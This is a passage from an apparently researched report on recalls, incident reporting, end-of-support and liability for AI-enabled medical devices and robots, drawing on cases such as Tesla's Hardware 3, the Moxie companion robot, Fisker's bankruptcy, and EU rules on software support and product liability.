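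Each pairing of a recall number and a device counts as one event, so a recall of four scanners that shared a faulty program would count as four events. The 182 events therefore represent fewer than 182 separate defects.

The 43.4% is a share of recalls; only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The share is also high partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. But the study's survival estimates, which allow for this, still show a decline in first recalls, with another 3.1% of devices having their first recall over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that. A robot maker would therefore have good reason to monitor a new model most closely in its first year.

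"Unresolved" here means the FDA hadn't terminated the recall, so the maker may already have corrected the devices. AI devices weren't unusual in this respect, since the FDA hadn't terminated 64% of recalls in GAO's data on all medical devices.

Lee and colleagues left out software updates not labelled as recalls. If a maker corrects a dangerous algorithm in a routine update or under a predetermined change control plan, the correction may be missing from their count. The omission would matter more for robots that get a new policy every few weeks.

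*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled at least once by August 2024. It also estimates hazard ratios, which compare how likely devices in two groups are to be recalled at any given time if they haven't been recalled already.

Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of standalone software, with a 95% credible interval from 1.92 to 10.66. In the raw counts, makers had recalled 12.1% of the combined devices and 2.1% of the standalone programs. Robots also combine software with hardware, but the ratio can't be applied directly to them because the combined group includes implants and imaging machines, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

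The evidence on clinical testing is weaker. Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices whose public documents lacked information about a clinical study, compared with devices that had one. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be zero. They still counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Lee and colleagues found a clearer association: devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Neither study was an experiment, and companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

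Recall records rarely list an update as the cause. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes listed for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, and changes in software accounted for only seven recalls. In 23% of cases, the maker was still investigating the cause. Most of these devices probably changed much less often than a robot's policy would, so updates could cause a larger share of robot recalls.

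### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

The FDA receives between two and four million reports a year about deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Makers, importers and hospitals have to report certain events, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The number of reports about a device is roughly

*R* = *N* × *p* × *r*

where *N* is the number of times people used it, *p* is the chance of a failure per use, and *r* is the share of failures that someone reports. The FDA knows *R* but usually neither *N* nor *r*. Suppose it has 100 reports. There might have been 200 failures in a million operations, with half reported, or 5,000 failures in 100,000 operations, with 2% reported. The failure rate would be 0.02% in the first case and 5% in the second, which is 250 times higher.

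Even compulsory reports can be missing. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a maker of warming blankets hadn't reported cases in which its blankets had burned patients' skin. Some reports are duplicates or mistakes. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one.

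Researchers can estimate a rate of reported harm if they know roughly how many operations took place. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues of 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in an estimated 1.75 million procedures. From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reported injuries or deaths per 100,000 procedures. This rate probably understates actual harm because some events go unreported, although the robot didn't necessarily cause the reported ones. The review calls these data the most comprehensive available, but they predate the da Vinci 5 and most surgical AI.

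Injury reports are more useful for warning that a device may have a defect than for measuring how often it fails. In 2026 Intuitive recalled stapler cartridges for its da Vinci robots after reports of four serious injuries and one death, according to MedTech Dive. The company could ask hospitals to stop using the cartridges without first calculating how often they failed.

### Adding AI to a device already in use

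Reuters investigated what happened when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent announced the change in 2021.

Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

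Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in roughly four years), about a ninefold increase. But if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation didn't change. Users may also have become more willing to report problems, especially after hearing about the lawsuits, and the update may have included changes unrelated to AI. The reports therefore can't establish that the AI made TruDi more dangerous, though such a large increase is a good reason to investigate.

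If the company has records of individual operations, it could test this by comparing location errors per operation before and after the update, for similar surgery. If surgeons can turn the AI features off, it could also compare operations with and without them on the same software version. Surgeons might use the features mainly in difficult cases, so this second comparison would have to allow for that.

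A robot maker is in a better position because its machines can record their working hours and software versions. It knows *N*, and *r* may be close to 1 for failures the robot can detect, such as a fall. The maker would still depend on people to report most of the harm the robot can't sense.

### Clearances that expire

Most AI devices reach the US market through a comparison with an earlier device, without a clinical trial. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring studies that follow patients forward in time or giving devices a clearance that lapses without confirming data. One of them, Tinglong Dai, told MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke clearances after five years if a device has no public clinical data, later validation or proof that it works in practice. At present, a device normally stays cleared unless the FDA acts against it. An expiry date would require the maker to show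 that the device should stay on the market.

The FDA may not have enough staff to handle the reviews that a five-year limit would require. Reuters counted 1,357 authorised AI devices, so the agency would have to review about 270 a year, on top of new applications. It already terminates most recalls late, and Reuters reports that one of its main AI units lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025.

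Five years is also a long time to wait, since half of the recalls in Ren and colleagues' study came within 458 days of authorisation. A robot with 13 policy updates a year would have had 65 updates after five years, and a clinical study of the first version would provide little evidence about the current one.

The lapse could itself cause harm if it stopped hospitals from using machines they already owned. Patients could then lose a device that worked well if its maker went bankrupt or couldn't afford a study. But if the lapse only stopped new sales, unproven machines would stay in use.

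A limit based on use would suit robots better. A regulator could permit the first 100 machines to work for a total of 200,000 hours, then allow more if the rate of serious failures was low enough. This follows Bishop and colleagues' argument that an operator needs enough confidence only for the next limited period. The maker would have to start collecting evidence at once, and the regulator could consider major changes to the learned policy at each step.

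### Which tools suit factories and homes

Most of the medical device recall system would work in factories because, like hospitals, they have fixed addresses, maintenance staff and inventories of their machines. A maker with 300 industrial customers could phone all of them after a serious recall. Factories could also be required, as hospitals are, to report serious injuries, which would help the maker notice a pattern that no single site could see.

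Households rarely have an equipment inventory, and they may ignore letters. A permanent serial number and a severity class would still be useful, but the robot itself would have to deliver the notice. In a Class I recall, it could stop doing the dangerous task until it received the remedy. A connected robot can also confirm which software it has installed, so the maker could phone only the owners whose robots haven't responded. To keep track of resold robots, the maker could have every robot ask for the owner's contact details when it is reset.

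Formal termination would be useful for both, but the test should be stricter than the FDA's. Before closing a recall, the maker should have to show that the machines have the new software and that the dangerous behaviour has become rarer per hour of use. If the maker later recalls the remedy, the original entry should link to the new recall.

Expiring clearances would be the hardest to adopt, because no US agency clears ordinary home or factory robots for safety before sale. A large factory could write a similar condition into its purchase contract, for example by paying the last instalment only after a year of satisfactory safety data. A household lacks that bargaining power, so a regulator would have to set the condition.

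## End of support and retirement

A recall works only while some company can and will supply the remedy. The remedy can become unavailable because the hardware is too weak for the newer policy, the maker no longer maintains the model, or the maker has gone out of business. In each case the robot may still run well.

### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla fitted a computer called Hardware 3 to its cars from early 2019 to early 2023. Some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, a software package that Tesla said would eventually drive without supervision. In April 2026 Elon Musk acknowledged that the computers and cameras in these cars aren't good enough for unsupervised driving, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Estimates of the number of cars range from 3.5 million to about 4 million.

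The main limit is how fast the computer can read its memory. According to *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级* (刘, 2026), Tesla's Hardware 3 reads about 48 gigabytes a second and its successor about 384. If the computer has to read every parameter of a policy 20 times a second, the policy can be at most 2.4 gigabytes on the older computer and 19.2 on the newer one. Musk told shareholders in December that the older computer should have had a third of the newer one's speed, but that a controller fault cut it to an eighth (Schock, 2026, *Tesla HW3*).

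Tesla made a smaller policy, v14 Lite, for its Hardware 3 cars and began sending it to them on 29 June 2026, 16 months after their last major update. Its engineers used knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce what a large one does. The driver still has to supervise the car. A robot maker that supported its oldest machines this way would have to test two policies at every release, because the small policy needs its own safety tests.

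After Tesla's v14 Lite update, some owners of cars with HW3 computers reported overheating alarms, and a few reported dead computers. 凤凰网's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑！大量车主报过热罢工 有人直接烧坏* (2026) mentions a circuit board at 96°C, above the 90°C alarm threshold. The same fault code had appeared for years before the update, often because of coolant problems, and Tesla hasn't confirmed that the update is linked to the failures. A policy that needs more computation could plausibly expose weak cooling in an old machine.

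Owners still don't know whether they will get new hardware, and Schock considers the retrofit practically dead. In April Musk talked of small factories in major cities that would replace computers and cameras. By July there was no timetable (Haberler, *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor*, 2026), and in October Tesla skipped a shareholder question about free upgrades (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). On 3 December Musk agreed that owners could move their FSD package to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no terms or date (新浪汽车, *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD*, 2026). According to Tesla's website, the transfer programme had ended on 31 March (Hale, *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, 2026).

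A retrofit is possible in principle. In August a private team put the newer computer into a 2022 Model 3, according to 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). The team reused the camera cables but had to replace every camera and hack some of the car's electronics. Nobody has tested that combination of body, computer and policy as a carmaker would.

### When a maker stops maintaining a model

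Rockwell Automation introduced the PLC-5, a controller for factory machinery, in 1986 and discontinued it in June 2017. Owners could keep running it, buy used modules, or move to a newer controller with adapters that preserved the existing wiring. Many factories can put off replacing it because the controller repeats a fixed program and the machinery around it changes little. A learned policy for picking parcels, however, would start to perform worse as soon as suppliers changed their packaging.

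Sony sold about 150,000 of its original Aibo robot dogs between 1999 and 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Former Sony engineers at a company called A-Fun took over the repairs, but they had to take many parts from other Aibos, which used up the remaining supply of robots.

### When the maker fails

Moxie was a $799 companion robot for children, many of them autistic. It sent its conversations to a language model in the cloud, so it couldn't talk without the servers that its maker, Embodied, paid for. Embodied failed to raise money and announced its closure around the start of December 2024. Most buyers would get no refund, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug*.

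Former staff then wrote OpenMoxie, a program that lets owners run a replacement server on a home computer. Embodied's letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, said that the company's cloud would close by 30 January and that each robot needed a final over-the-air update before then. Owners had about eight weeks from the first announcement, and less from the letter. A robot kept in storage throughout that time would have missed the update. Embodied promised no patches, technical help or warranty for this setup.

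The German company Vorwerk closed its robot vacuum maker, Neato Robotics, in 2023. It promised at least five years of cloud service but ended the service in late 2025. Owners could still start a clean by pressing the button on the robot, but they lost the app, including its schedules and maps.

Another company may also buy a failed robot maker's assets. Aldebaran, the French maker of the humanoids Pepper and NAO, went into receivership in June 2025, and Maxvision of Shenzhen bought its main assets the following month. After such a sale, customers' support depends on what the buyer agreed to take on.

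The carmaker Fisker is a clear example of a manufacturer failing while its vehicles still needed safety fixes. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, with about 11,000 of its Ocean electric cars on the road and five recalls open in the US. Two recalls needed parts, including one of 8,204 cars whose door handles could stick, according to NHTSA. The other three needed only software. NHTSA recorded that one of these covered 6,864 cars that could suddenly lose drive power, and that Fisker was to fix them with an over-the-air update.

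Fisker's first liquidation plan capped recall spending at $750,000, according to longform.social's *Fisker’s recall funding plan challenged by NHTSA in bankruptcy court*. That is about $91 for each car in the door-handle recall, if none of the money went to replacing water pumps. Owners would have paid for labour. The Justice Department objected that the law makes "no distinction between parts and labor", Carscoops reported. The plan that a judge approved in October 2024 made Fisker's estate pay for both.

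American Lease, a New York company, had agreed to buy the roughly 3,000 unsold cars for $46 million. Just before the October hearing, it learned that the cars couldn't be moved to another server, according to InsideEVs. It then agreed to pay another $2.5 million to keep the cloud running for five years. Dnistran (2024), in *Fisker Ocean Recall Costs Will Be Covered By The Automaker, Judge Rules*, reported that every Ocean would stay connected.

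American Lease and the Fisker Owners Association, which has about 4,000 members, never signed their agreement on private owners' cars. American Lease asked the association to pay 58% of the running costs but refused its request for itemised invoices. Private owners lost their connection, and a pending software recall could not go ahead, according to Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company*. A court had protected the owners' right to a free remedy, but nobody could deliver one for that recall.

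Owners have reverse-engineered some of the software, bought spare parts in bulk and sent skilled volunteers around Europe to make repairs. But the core driving software came from Magna and other suppliers, so the volunteers can't simply rewrite the code that controls drive power.

### Five options after support ends

The owner of an unsupported robot has five main options, and can combine some of them.

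| Option | Remaining hazard | Who must act | Recorded data | Access keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the software | Drift continues and new security flaws stay open | Owner disconnects the robot | Owner keeps or deletes local recordings, maker deletes its copies | Maker locks the update-signing keys away offline |
| Narrow the operating domain | The policy can still fail inside the smaller domain | Owner, with limits set in the safety controller | Owner keeps incident records to check the limits | Owner needs the password for the safety settings |
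| Disable learned functions | Simple functions still wear, and people take over harder tasks | Maker, in a last update | Robot stops recording what it no longer needs | Maker gives the owner local control |
| Transfer maintenance | The new maintainer may introduce regressions | Maker, new maintainer and owner, by contract | Owner agrees before recordings change hands | Maker replaces its signing keys with the new maintainer's |
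| Decommission | Batteries can catch fire, and parts may return to use | Owner and recycler | Owner and maker erase every copy, except accident records | Maker cancels the robot's credentials |

Freezing a robot's software is cheap and sometimes sensible for an arm that works behind a safety fence. Disconnecting the robot from the network removes many security risks, but not all, since attackers took over Unitree's robots through Bluetooth. It also cuts the robot off from fleet monitoring, so its owner won't find out if robots of the same model start dropping loads elsewhere.

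Narrowing a robot's operating domain works best when the separate safety controller enforces the limits. For example, halving the robot's top speed cuts the maximum energy of a collision to a quarter, whatever the policy does. A keep-out sign is less reliable because it depends on everyone reading it.

A robot can sometimes work almost as well without its learned functions. The success rate of Amazon's Robin would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points if the robot went back to conventional grip selection. A humanoid that balances with a learned policy has no such fallback and can only sit or lie down without that policy.

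When a maker transfers support to a new maintainer, it shouldn't hand over its old signing keys, because former employees may still have copies. Under a scheme like Uptane, it can instead replace them with the new maintainer's keys. The contract should also require the new maintainer to deliver safety fixes even during a dispute over money.

Third parties may want to add functions as well as maintain old ones. *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Comma AI offered hands-free driving for the Ocean in July 2026. Comma AI had relevant experience, since its system works with more than 325 other cars. But if the new software and the car's brakes interact badly, Fisker no longer has engineers to help find out why.

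A robot maker that is closing down can easily forget the personal recordings it holds. Embodied shared what children said to its robot Moxie with companies such as Google and OpenAI, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*. In its letter about OpenMoxie, Embodied didn't tell parents what would happen to those recordings. US bankruptcy law limits sales of personal data that would break a company's own privacy policy, but a maker could avoid the problem by deleting the recordings while it still has staff to do it.

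### Switching robots off remotely

A maker could also disable every unsupported robot over the network. That would be reasonable if the robots had a defect likely to kill someone. But it would harm people who depend on them, and the maker may know little about those people.

The closest medical case is the artificial retina made by the American company Second Sight. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. Some users lost their restored vision when a part failed and nobody could supply a replacement. The loss of Moxie was emotional. *I love you… goodbye*, in Popular Science, reports that parents filmed their children saying goodbye to the robot.

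Disabling a robot can cause more injuries than it prevents. For example, a home robot that lifts people out of bed might drop someone once in 50,000 lifts after its support ends. If tired relatives would drop someone once in 10,000 lifts, disabling the robot would make falls five times as common. Whoever makes that decision has to compare the robot with what people will actually do without it, and they may not hire a nurse.

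A better design would let the maker disable one function at a time, with months of notice. The robot could stop cooking but continue lifting until someone confirmed that other help had arrived. The maker would have to guard the disabling command closely, since anyone who stole it could stop every robot at once. When the company closes, it should remove the command or give it to a regulator.

### Unsupported robots on the used market

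A machine can stay in service after its support ends, but its price falls. *Here's How Much A 2023 Fisker Ocean Has Deprecated In Three Years* (Brownell, 2026) reports that the Ocean lost over 75% of its value in that time. The owners' association now publishes a guide for prospective buyers. Some of these buyers know what they are getting, but others will be people who couldn't afford a supported machine and can't afford repairs either.

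Resale can also move a robot out of its operating domain. An arm that worked behind a fence for eight years might end up in a small workshop with no fence and an operator who never received the handbook. The seller should pass on the maintenance record, the safety settings and the date when support ends, and should erase recordings and maps of the old site. The maker can also show the end-of-support date on the robot's screen at every start.

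### When to retire an unsupported robot

A simple rule is to retire the robot when the harm expected from another year of use exceeds the cost of a year without it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious accident when the robot is new and unmonitored, *L* the average cost of an accident, and *g* the yearly growth in that chance from wear and changing surroundings. Monitoring prevents a share *m* of accidents, and losing the robot's service costs *B* a year. The owner should retire the robot at the age *t* when

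*p*(1 + *g*)ᵗ(1 − *m*)*L* = *B*

or

*t* = ln(*B* / (*p*(1 − *m*)*L*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

For example, suppose the annual chance of an accident costing $90,000 starts at 1%, expected harm grows 20% a year, monitoring prevents half of all accidents, and the service is worth $4,000 a year. With monitoring, expected harm starts at $450 a year and reaches $4,000 after 12 years. Without monitoring, it starts at $900 and reaches $4,000 after 8.2 years.

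| When monitoring ends | When to retire the robot |
|---|---|
| Not before retirement | 12 years |
| After 5 years | 8.2 years |
| After 10 years | At once |

In the last row, expected harm doubles from about $2,800 to $5,600 a year on the day monitoring stops, so the robot is already too old to keep. The owner therefore needs to know well in advance when monitoring will end, or the robot will keep working while the owner looks for a replacement.

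When monitoring ends, the retirement date moves earlier by ln(1/(1 − *m*))/ln(1 + *g*), or 3.8 years here, however valuable the service is. For a person who can't get out of bed alone and would lose $20,000 a year by giving up the robot, the date moves from 20.8 years to 17. Owners lose more years of use if monitoring had been preventing more accidents. If it had prevented 90% of them, the date would move by 12.6 years.

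An owner can recover some of that time by limiting the robot to a narrower domain. If this halves the remaining accidents but reduces the robot's value to $3,000 a year, the unmonitored robot can work until 10.4 years instead of 8.2.

The inputs are rough, and *g*, the yearly growth rate of accidents, is the least certain. Once monitoring ends, nobody measures whether accidents are growing by 20% a year or 40%, so the owner should assume a higher rate than the last one observed. Putting a price on injuries is also uncomfortable, but an owner who refuses to do so must still decide how long to keep the robot.

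The rule has to count harm to everyone, including visitors and workers. An owner who expected to pay only a quarter of accident costs would keep the unmonitored robot for 15.8 years, almost twice as long as the rule allows. Liability law can narrow that gap by making someone pay the remaining costs.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, is the first broad European rule on how long makers must support products containing software. It covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including factory arms and household robots. It excludes medical devices and type-approved cars, which have their own rules, so it wouldn't have helped the owner of a surgical robot or a Fisker Ocean.

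From 11 December 2027, a maker must fix security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long it expects people to use the product. The period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The maker must tell buyers the month and year support will end. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later, so a robot that has spent three years in storage can still get the updates it missed.

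Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The Act doesn't limit this duty to the support period, so a maker may have to report a flaw in an old robot that it no longer has to repair.

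Five years is less than half the twelve-year service life that statisticians assume for an industrial robot. The Act sets five years as the minimum but requires support for as long as a product is expected to be used, so five years isn't enough for a machine that people will use for twelve. But a maker of a new kind of humanoid can argue that nobody knows how long it will last, and authorities won't have the service records they need to judge that claim for the first few years.

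The Act also covers only security. If a robot starts walking into glass doors because offices have more of them, the maker has no duty under this law to retrain its policy, since no attacker is involved. A company that is about to close must notify the authorities in advance and, as far as possible, its users, but the Act doesn't require anyone else to take over the fixes.

### Who pays when an update never comes

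The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, if the cause was within the maker's control. The rule therefore covers ordinary safety as well as security. If a humanoid knocks over a child because the maker never corrected a known fault in its policy, the family could claim compensation. If the maker sent the correction and the owner didn't install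 it, the maker shouldn't be liable on that ground.

The directive doesn't itself require makers to supply updates, and it doesn't state that liability ends with the advertised support period. It defines control partly by whether the maker can supply updates. A company that stops supporting a model but still has its engineers and signing keys might therefore still be liable, though courts will have to settle this. That could encourage makers to offer longer support, but it could also encourage them to disable old robots, which would be worse for anyone who relies on one.

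Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the individual product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a robot works for twelve years, the directive normally wouldn't cover harm it causes in the last two, when wear is worst. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so a warehouse would need a contract to recover the cost of crushed stock, although an injured worker could still claim.

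A right to compensation is also worth little if the company is bankrupt. Owners of Fisker Ocean cars in Sweden claimed 147,800 kronor each for warranties and missing parts, and those who settled will get about 41,000, or 28%, according to 新浪汽车's *Fisker瑞典破产案结束，Ocean车主和解款不足原索赔额的1/3* (2026). The directive helps somewhat with imported robots, because an injured person can also claim against the EU importer. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that no longer exist, but they don't have to.

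### Code escrow and support funds

Under a code escrow agreement, the maker deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to customers if the maker fails or ends support. For a robot with a learned policy, the deposit would also need to include the policy's parameters, the training code and data, the test scenarios and simulator, the calibration software, and a way to authorise new signing keys. Home recordings in the training data would have to be removed or kept under strict access rules.

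The deposit also has to produce working software. American Lease paid tens of millions of dollars before it learned that it couldn't switch its cars to another server. A customer should insist that an outside engineer build the software from the deposit once a year, install it on a spare robot and run the standard tests. Otherwise the first attempt to build it will come after the people who understood the system have left.

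Publishing everything is simpler and gives every owner the same chance. Electrek argues that software should become public whenever a maker of cloud-dependent vehicles goes out of business. The Cyber Resilience Act's introductory text encourages makers to consider releasing source code once support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue the work. Public release works well for a toy or a vacuum cleaner, but with a heavy robot it also helps attackers find flaws that many owners will never patch. A single maintainer with a duty to supply fixes would therefore be safer, provided someone pays for the work.

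Funding is the harder part. The $2.5 million for Fisker's cloud came to about $45 per car per year if it covered all 11,000 cars, and there was still a dispute over running costs. A team that retrains and tests a policy costs much more. If a minimal team costs $1.5 million a year and has to work for seven years, from the end of a five-year support period to the end of a twelve-year service life, the total is $10.5 million. Spread over 10,000 robots, that adds $1,050 to the price of each, which buyers of an expensive machine might accept. With only 500 robots the increase is $21,000 each, so small makers would have to share a maintainer or build on a common policy that someone else supports.

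The maker should pay into the fund with each sale and keep the money in a trust that creditors can't reach. Fisker owed more than $1 billion, and its lenders would have taken an ordinary bank account labelled "support" along with its other assets. Even a maintainer with the code, keys and money might have to stop updating foreign-made mobile robots in the US in January 2029, because the waiver that permits those updates is guaranteed only until then.
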